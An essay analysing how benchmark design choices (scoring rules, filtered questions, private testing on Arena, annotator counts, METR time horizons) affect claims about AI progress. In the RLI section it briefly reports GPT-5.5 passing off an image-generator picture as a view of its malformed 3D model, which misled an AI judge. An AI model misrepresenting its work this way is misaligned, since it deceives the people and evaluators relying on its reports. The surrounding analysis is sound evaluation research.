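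Strict scoring still suits people who have to rely on the answers, as in the legal test that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination. But a researcher trying to forecast next year's models would learn more from the accuracy per step. ARC-AGI-3 squares a system's efficiency, which also makes the score nonlinear. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a rise from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, but because of the squaring, this rise does not directly measure how much more efficiently the models play.

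Recent tests at Epoch AI show how the choice of scoring can change the apparent pace of progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the rubric points. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard the group expects of an employee. A chart of rubric points would show the leading models about two thirds of the way to full marks, while a chart of whether models meet the standard would still show zero. On the second chart, the first model to pass will look like a breakthrough.

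*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's gains on ordinary text-based work have mostly been broad and gradual, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks. It included only tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, so the finding may not hold for work that is still out of reach.

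### Two tests of paid work

In October 2025, two benchmarks of paid work gave very different impressions of the same generation of AI systems. On GDPval, the best model's work was as good as a professional's almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best system succeeded on one project in 40.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It selects the occupations in each sector that pay the most in total wages and that people do mainly on a computer. This gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client.

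Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought most of the 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. RLI excludes projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects lean heavily towards animation, product design, architecture and audio. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of their features.

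| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts from their own work | Past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the work as good as a professional's, or better | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
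| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Neither the choice of models nor the treatment of ties can explain the gap. Both tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and both count ties as successes. RLI may be somewhat stricter because it requires work that a client would accept, but most of the failures there were not close calls. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. For example, one system delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

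The kind of work matters more. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) attribute the gap partly to RLI's longer projects and partly to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. They also suspect that the first RLI results understated what the models could do, because the models had an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. Missing information is a less likely cause because both benchmarks normally supply everything a task requires, though Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse on GDPval when the request leaves out context.

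RLI's main score also obscured differences between the systems. The best of the six completed about six projects and the worst about two. Evaluators found clear differences when they compared two systems' attempts at the same project and judged which came closer to completing it, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, but high agreement was nearly unavoidable because almost every attempt failed. If each evaluator had passed 2.5% of the projects at random, they would have agreed on about 95%.

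The big advance came at different times on the two benchmarks. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the best GDPval score rose by 26 points and the best RLI score by less than two. Since then, RLI has had the larger rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. GDPval had much less room for such a rise. Artificial Analysis still used GDPval's tasks in September, but it compares models with one another instead of with professionals, so its results can't extend the series that reached 74%.

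Part of RLI's rise comes from changes to the test conditions. By mid-2026 each model had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. The organisation did not rerun its older models in this setup, so it is unknown how much they would have gained from it. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new setup, about half of Fable 5's result. That difference is better evidence of progress between models than the rise from 2.5%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

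The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge so that its pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then had it grade two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the improvement look three to five times as large. A developer who tested the judge only on rankings would have missed this error. In one case, GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model of a bathroom. A human evaluator who opened the 3D model could see that it was malformed, but the AI judge couldn't reliably operate the software.

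RLI's rapid doubling can't go on for long, since two more doublings from 41.3% would take the score past 100%. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against reading the score as a share of the world's jobs. Brand and Burnham similarly argue that because both benchmarks use self-contained tasks, high scores would mean that people delegate more of their work, not that AI could replace whole jobs.

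### Questions kept because models failed them

Some creators make a new benchmark hard for current models by removing the questions those models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Its creators tested each proposed question on leading models of the time and rejected it if the models got it right. APEX-Agents tests work in law, banking and consulting. Brand and Burnham say that its creators used language models to help make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this took the tasks away from ordinary work.

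Models start with low scores on such a test because its creators removed the questions those models could answer. Suppose today's models can answer 700 of 1,000 proposed questions and the creators keep only the other 300. The models start near zero. A new model that can answer the same 700 and half of the rest scores 50% on the benchmark, although on the full 1,000 questions the improvement is only from 70% to 85%. The larger gain is useful for learning what has become possible, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how much better the model will be at the questions people usually ask.

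Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* started low and then rose sharply. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that most models scored below 10% and that Grok 4 reached about 25%. In late 2026, Anthropic listed 74.2% for Fable 5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models could use tools, so their scores are only loosely comparable with the early ones, but lucky guesses can't explain a rise this large.

Filtering also puts the models used as the filter at a disadvantage. If two equally good models with unrelated strengths can each answer 60% of the proposed questions, and the creators filter with only one of them, that model scores 0% on the remaining questions while the other scores 60%. Real models share many strengths, which makes the gap much smaller, and creators can reduce it further by filtering with several companies' models. The filter models will also have missed some questions by chance. On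 a second attempt they will get a few of those right, so their scores will rise even though the models haven't improved.

Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to survive this kind of selection than sound ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 70% of the other 950. The filter removes those 665 sound questions and keeps 285. If no model matches a wrong key, it also keeps all 50 faulty questions, and their share rises from 5% to 15%. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If many of those errors remain, scores on a benchmark designed to start low will also stop rising before they reach 100%.

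### Many attempts, one published score

Companies can raise a score by tailoring their models to the benchmark's definition of a good answer. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test when preparing a student for the SAT. On Arena, where visitors vote for the answer they prefer, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and topics popular on the site.

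*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In the paper's simulation, a company that tested ten versions raised its best score by about 100 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes. The researchers also entered several versions on Arena themselves and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

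Arena disputed the simulation and replied that it publishes a score only for the version that a company releases. How much this answers the criticism depends on why the versions' scores differ. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions. If visitors prefer some versions by that much, the company has found and released a more popular model. But if the versions are identical, the highest score came from luck and should fall as new votes come in.

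The effect on the trend depends on whether the practice spreads. A company that tested one version last year and ten this year will probably show an improvement even if its training methods are no better. The real part of that improvement is that the model pleases Arena's voters more, which may or may not make it more useful for tasks such as preparing a correct tax return.

### METR's time horizon

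METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of time, so its scale doesn't end at 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Since 2019, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months.

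The calculation assumes that tasks become steadily harder for a model as the time they take people grows. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, then

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

The odds of success are even when the task length t equals the horizon h, and β describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which gives a shorter horizon of h / 4^(1/β). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

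The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects the horizon, but not necessarily its growth rate. If β stays about the same across models, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. For a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% threshold delays the trend by about ten months.

Errors in the human times work in a similar way. If the people METR timed took twice as long as a regular employee on every task because the project was unfamiliar, then every horizon should be halved, but the doubling time is still right. If they were slow mainly on the long tasks, the times exaggerate the progress of recent models, because only those models can do the long tasks.

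A doubling of an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time people take to complete it. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, longer tasks were harder, much as METR had assumed. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models seemed to advance faster than they did while their horizons were growing within that range, but this is no reason to dismiss the growth beyond it.

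The trend also held when the tasks changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR fixed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones. Growth was somewhat faster under the new estimates, with horizons doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023.

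For the newest models, the estimates have become very uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete nearly everything. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those figures are almost four doublings apart, which is more than two years of progress at the seven-month rate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could give only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

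Technical choices matter more when progress is measured over a short period. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. If horizons double every seven months, a 20% fall equals about two months of progress. That hardly changes a trend covering several years, but it could easily change a claim that progress sped up over the past few months.

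The tasks also limit what the trend describes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that they all have answers that software can score, and AI training works best on that kind of task. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from RLI but couldn't, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. For example, a professional can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly but current models can't do it well, while models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

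METR's data therefore support the conclusion that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially for years, regardless of the threshold or version of the task collection. They don't establish whether the current doubling time is closer to four months or seven, and they provide little evidence about how fast AI is improving at animation or architecture.

### Progress across many definitions

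A claim of rapid progress is better supported if it holds on tests whose creators made different choices. GDPval, RLI and METR's tasks differ in who wrote them, who graded the work and what counts as success, and AI made large gains on all three within a year or two. The workers in Mertens and colleagues' study used another standard and also saw broad improvement. Wrong labels in one answer key, or one company's effort to please one group of voters, could not produce gains in all four.

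The same is true over a shorter period when successive models are compared on many tests. Anthropic's page compares its latest generation with the previous one on 14 benchmarks, covering subjects from programming and finding software vulnerabilities to protein design and reading charts. The newer model scores higher on all 14, so no choice of weights could give the older one a higher overall score. Anthropic chose which benchmarks to list, but it would have had to leave out a great many to hide a general decline.

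The amount of measured progress, however, depends on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 gained 4.6 points over Fable 5.1 on the rubric for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, and 37.3 points on a test of controlling simulated robots. The score on an index that combines many benchmarks depends on what the index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software part. An index with more mathematics would have shown a larger improvement.

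Some evidence of AI progress comes from outside benchmarks. In November 2026, according to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reported that about 1,000 AI agents working together had taken 30 hours to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, so the agents didn't discover it, but formalising it was a very large piece of work, and its success didn't depend on a selection of questions, a rubric or a vote.

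## What can benchmark makers and readers do about it?

Most people choosing an AI system will keep relying on benchmarks, because few can wait to see whether it achieves something like formalising a famous theorem. Benchmark creators can't avoid subjective choices, but they can explain them, collect labels that suit the question they are asking, and publish how much the result depends on each choice.

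### Reasons for each design decision

Questioning a choice costs least before anyone has paid for labels. Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD), the framework by Liu and colleagues, divides the work into five modules, each covering one group of decisions. Creators must describe each decision, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. A worksheet of 20 questions guides them through the process.

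Suppose the shop's team defines a helpful reply as one that lets the customer solve the problem, and justifies this by saying that the shop wants fewer follow-up messages. The team could check whether customers who received replies labeled helpful wrote back less often. If they didn't, the team would have to reconsider the definition or the labels before testing any AI system.

Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three existing benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM.

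| Module | Decisions it covers | Findings about HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which abilities to measure, and why | The creators split "practical utility" into seven qualities, but described accuracy only as an umbrella term for accuracy-like measures |
| Content | Which items could reveal those abilities | They reused BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to measure social bias without explaining why it was suitable |
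| Adaptation | How to present items to a system | They gave every model the same five worked examples |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | They used up to 1,000 items per dataset, but did not say how they picked them |
| Evidence | How to turn answers into scores | They measured one kind of bias by counting words associated with demographic groups |

HELM's creators described the word count in the last row well. They listed the groups and the words, including surnames such as Gomez and Martinez for Hispanic people, and treated equal counts for all groups as the ideal. But they gave little reason for that ideal. Another benchmark maker might prefer counts that match each group's share of the population, and a model could look biased by one standard and fair by the other.

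ECBD is good at exposing missing reasons, but Liu and colleagues left it to future work to test whether it helps people build better benchmarks. They also read only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so some of the missing reasons may appear on a website or in the code. They warn that the documentation and experiments could be expensive, and that creators might treat the worksheet as a box-ticking exercise. Describing a choice takes little work, though, since the creators already know what they chose. Most of the expense comes from gathering evidence, which a small team could limit to the choices most likely to change the result.

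### How many people should label each item?

Benchmark creators who pay for labels have to choose between more items and more annotators per item, and researchers seem to give opposite advice. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that creators often need more than ten. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved that if the budget is large enough, the best way to find the better of two systems on yes/no questions is to collect one label per item and spend the rest of the money on more items.

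This second result is surprising because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single label. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time (3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³). Wrong labels multiply the expected gap between two systems by 2q − 1, where q is the accuracy of the labels. Three votes raise this factor from 0.60 to 0.79, making the gap 1.32 times as large.

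Spending the same money on three times as many items, rather than on three votes per item, divides the random error in the measured gap between two systems by √3, or 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that three votes never enlarge the gap by more than a factor of 1.5, whatever the annotators' accuracy, so the extra items always help more. The full proof needs a more precise calculation of how often the worse system wins by chance.

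The table below applies this to a budget of 1,500 labels. On 12% of the items only the first system is right, and on 8% only the second is, so the first system's true lead is four points.

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the key | Expected lead | Chance that the better system comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80% | 2.4 points | 98% |
| 3 | 500 | 90% | 3.2 points | 94% |
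| 5 | 300 | 94% | 3.5 points | 90% |

The single labels give the least accurate scores but the most reliable ranking. Dorner and Hardt also compared nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found that one label per item was consistently best.

Dorner and Hardt define the right answer as the one most of the annotator pool would give, and assume that labelling errors don't favour the worse system. That assumption can fail if a system has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, as large ImageNet models had. They also make exceptions to using single labels for creators who need an exact score, or for whom new items are expensive. An expert's original maths problem, for example, may cost far more than a second opinion on its answer. Even creators who plan to use single labels should first collect several per item on a small sample, to find and fix unclear instructions.

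Korn and Welty's advice comes from simulations they ran with two colleagues for *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The team built a simulator from real sets of human ratings, including DICES. It produced one model whose answers varied in the same way as people's and another whose answers were partly distorted. The team then looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell the two apart reliably.

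When they scored the models on agreement with the majority label, one or two annotators per item worked best on four of the five sets of ratings. The exception was a set of tweets with 12 possible labels. When they scored how closely each model matched the full spread of people's answers, the best number of annotators per item was between 40 and 240. The simulations' accuracy results therefore largely agree with Dorner and Hardt.

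The advice differs because benchmark creators want to estimate different things. Suppose 60% of people would call one comment toxic and 95% would say the same of another. Both comments have the same majority label, so the exact split matters little to a creator comparing how often systems match that label, but a creator testing whether a system can detect that the first comment divides people has to measure it. The measured share for that comment would typically be off by about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100.

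Korn and Welty add that about 1,000 labels can be enough if creators divide them well, but that may leave very few items. For toxic comments, the best result came from 120 annotators per comment, which leaves only about eight comments. These might be enough to separate two simulated models, but they could not represent the many forms of toxicity. The figure of ten annotators is also only a rough guide. At the same budgets, the score for matching the spread had its narrowest margins of error with one to eight annotators, although the difference between the models was often smaller there too. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their advice on newly collected labels.

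Extra votes are also a poor substitute for capable annotators. In *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022) repeated the crowdworker checks from Northcutt and colleagues' study of wrong labels in nine test sets. In three of the nine, the new majority labels matched the old ones no better than chance, though the items had been picked because they looked suspicious and were unusually hard to label. Reliability improved in every case in a small pilot with more experienced workers, so a benchmark creator whose annotators barely agree should try better-qualified ones before paying for more votes.

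### Scores that keep the disagreement

A majority vote ignores who cast each vote, even if one annotator approves almost everything and another almost nothing. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a way to allow for such habits. Annotators rate each answer on a short scale, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and the calculation then works as follows:

1. Use majority votes to estimate how common each level of quality is, and assume at first that every annotator is nearly always right.
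2. Calculate the probability that each answer belongs to each level, given the votes it received.
3. Use these probabilities to estimate each annotator's habits, such as how often they call a partly correct answer correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.
5. Give each answer its expected credit. With 0, 0.5 and 1 point for the three levels, an answer that is equally likely to be correct or partly correct earns 0.75.
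6. Average the credit for each system, then repeat the average on 1,000 random redraws of the items to get a margin of error.

For example, suppose half the replies in the shop's test are good and half are bad. Two lenient annotators each approve 90% of good replies and 60% of bad ones, while a strict annotator approves 60% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. Both lenient annotators approve a particular reply, and the strict one rejects it. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324 if the reply is good and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324 if it is bad. A majority vote would give the reply a full point, but STABLEVAL gives it half a point because it is equally likely to be good or bad.

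Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on MT-Bench, using 65 people's judgements of answers by six models. They repeatedly left out some of the annotators and measured how much the ranking changed. On average, a model's rank had a standard deviation of 0.26 places under majority voting and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. With all the annotators included, the two methods ranked the models in the same order, although one model's score rose by 14 points.

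STABLEVAL did not help everywhere. Two other datasets had only two systems each, and the order of the systems never changed under either method. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, the ranking was slightly less stable than under majority voting. In simulations with only three labels per answer, STABLEVAL's scores were also further from the truth. An older method from 1979, which estimates annotators' habits in a similar way but then settles on the most likely label, had the smallest errors in every simulation.

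STABLEVAL is therefore most useful when annotators disagree a lot and each has judged enough answers to reveal their habits. An ordinary computer can run the calculation. But the method assumes that each answer has one true level of quality, so it may treat people who consistently see a joke differently from the majority as unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that it could obscure minority views, which perspectivists want to keep.

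A creator who wants to keep those views can score systems against the full distribution of labels. Pandita and colleagues' version, called total variation, adds up the differences between the share of people who chose each label and the share that the system gives it:

distance = |p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + …

Here p is the system's share for a label and h is the people's share. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. The benchmark's score is the average distance over all items.

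In the item about the person gliding with a parachute, 50 people chose entailment, 50 chose neutral and nobody chose contradiction. A system that divides its answer evenly between entailment and neutral has a distance of 0 from the human answers. One that puts everything on neutral has a distance of 1, and one that puts everything on contradiction has a distance of 2. Under the original answer key, the last two systems would both score zero.

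To use this method, benchmark makers need many labels per item, and systems have to state probabilities or answer each question repeatedly. The method also rewards a system for predicting people's mistakes. If 10% of annotators misread a sentence, a system gets the best score by giving their answer a 10% probability. The method is therefore a reasonable choice for judgements of offensiveness but a bad one for questions about drug doses.

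### Results under several definitions

Benchmark makers can score the same systems under several defensible definitions of what they're measuring and publish all the results. They should choose the definitions before they see any scores, so they can't leave one out because their preferred system falls behind under it. If the same system leads under every definition, readers don't have to agree on which definition is best.

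Bonagiri and colleagues did a limited version of this with MT-Bench. Its annotators compared two answers at a time and could declare a tie, so the researchers had to decide how to score ties. They tried six ways. The table gives the scores of the top three models, all now old, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1 | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo |
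|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 75.4 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 3.0 |
| Quarter of a point | 80.6 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 1.4 |
| Half a point | 84.7 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 0.7 |
| Three quarters of a point | 88.8 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| Count as wins | 93.0 | 93.9 | 86.9 | −0.9 |
| Leave out | 87.3 | 87.0 | 79.5 | 0.3 |

GPT-4's score varied by almost 18 points, but the ranking of the five models changed only when ties counted as wins, and then only the top two swapped places.

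A creator who publishes such results should give the range of one model's lead over another as well as the range of each score. GPT-4 led Claude v1 by between 6.1 and 8.6 points under every treatment. But GPT-4's scores run from 75.4 to 93.0 and Claude v1's from 66.8 to 86.9, so a reader who saw only these overlapping ranges might think that either model could be better.

This check took almost no extra work because it reused existing votes, but it changed only the scoring. All six versions relied on the same annotators' idea of a better answer. To compare different meanings of "helpful", the shop would need to write new instructions and collect new labels. When comparing two systems, it could relabel only the replies on which their verdicts differ, since the other replies add the same amount to both scores. If the systems differ on 15 of the 100 replies, the shop needs new labels for only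 those 15 under the second definition.

### Who gets to define the task

Somebody still has to choose which definitions to try with these methods. *The Benchmark Trap* supports more rigorous testing, but argues that technical fixes don't change who holds power. Many of the organisations that decide how to evaluate AI also build it and profit from its use. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but few become standards, and the most popular ones increasingly come from well-funded companies and research groups. Researchers who work on a neglected language may get little recognition for real progress, because the leading benchmarks don't measure it.

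The paper draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which harm can arise from many people following ordinary rules with good intentions. It calls the injustice in benchmarking avoidable, because powerful companies could change the rules but don't. It also describes plain conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and promoted its o3 model with the model's score on that benchmark. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until o3 was released, and OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Correcting the answer key would not have revealed any of this to readers.

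The paper proposes local, repeated evaluation for particular uses, in which the people affected can debate and contest the criteria. It recommends that regulators provide the places and resources for this. It argues that public voting on sites such as Arena is not enough because visitors can't debate the terms of the comparison and companies use their votes to improve commercial products.

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls it surprising that model rankings match on ImageNet and ImageNot, two datasets with very different content. The match suggests that the people who choose a benchmark's content have less influence over which models win than critics fear. A shared test also lets an unknown research group show that its method beats a famous company's, which would be harder if every community used its own test.

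This reply works well when the question is which method is better at a given task, but not when the question is which tasks deserve the effort. ImageNot kept ImageNet's task of sorting pictures and wasn't designed to serve people whom ImageNet had neglected. In Thellmann and colleagues' study, replacing translated exam questions with questions about Sweden reversed the order of about a quarter of the model pairs.

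*The Benchmark Trap* accepts that science needs shared standards, but it doesn't test whether wider participation would produce better ones. Consulting participants would take time, and they would often disagree, so someone would still have to make the final choice. The effort is easiest to justify when people can't opt out of the system under test, such as one that decides who receives a public benefit. For a comparison of two programming assistants, it may be enough to publish the definition and the funding source.

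### Checking a claim that one system beats another

A reader who sees a claim that system A beats system B can check the following:

- Do the definition of success and a few sample items resemble the intended use?
- Did both systems have the same tools, budget and number of attempts?
- Could chance explain the lead? If exactly one system is right on a share d of the n items, the 95% margin of error on the lead is about 2√(d/n). With 1,000 items and a share of 20%, that is 2.8 points.
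- Is the lead more than twice the share of contested items? If so, no choice between defensible answers can reverse it.
- Who checked the answer key? An audit that relies on AI models can miss mistakes that the models share.
- If people judged the answers, who were they, and do they resemble the people who will use the system?
- If an LLM judge graded the answers, did the creators run it several times and publish how much the scores varied?
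- Who paid for the benchmark, and did either company see the items in advance?
- Does A still lead under another reasonable scoring rule, and on a benchmark from creators who made different choices?
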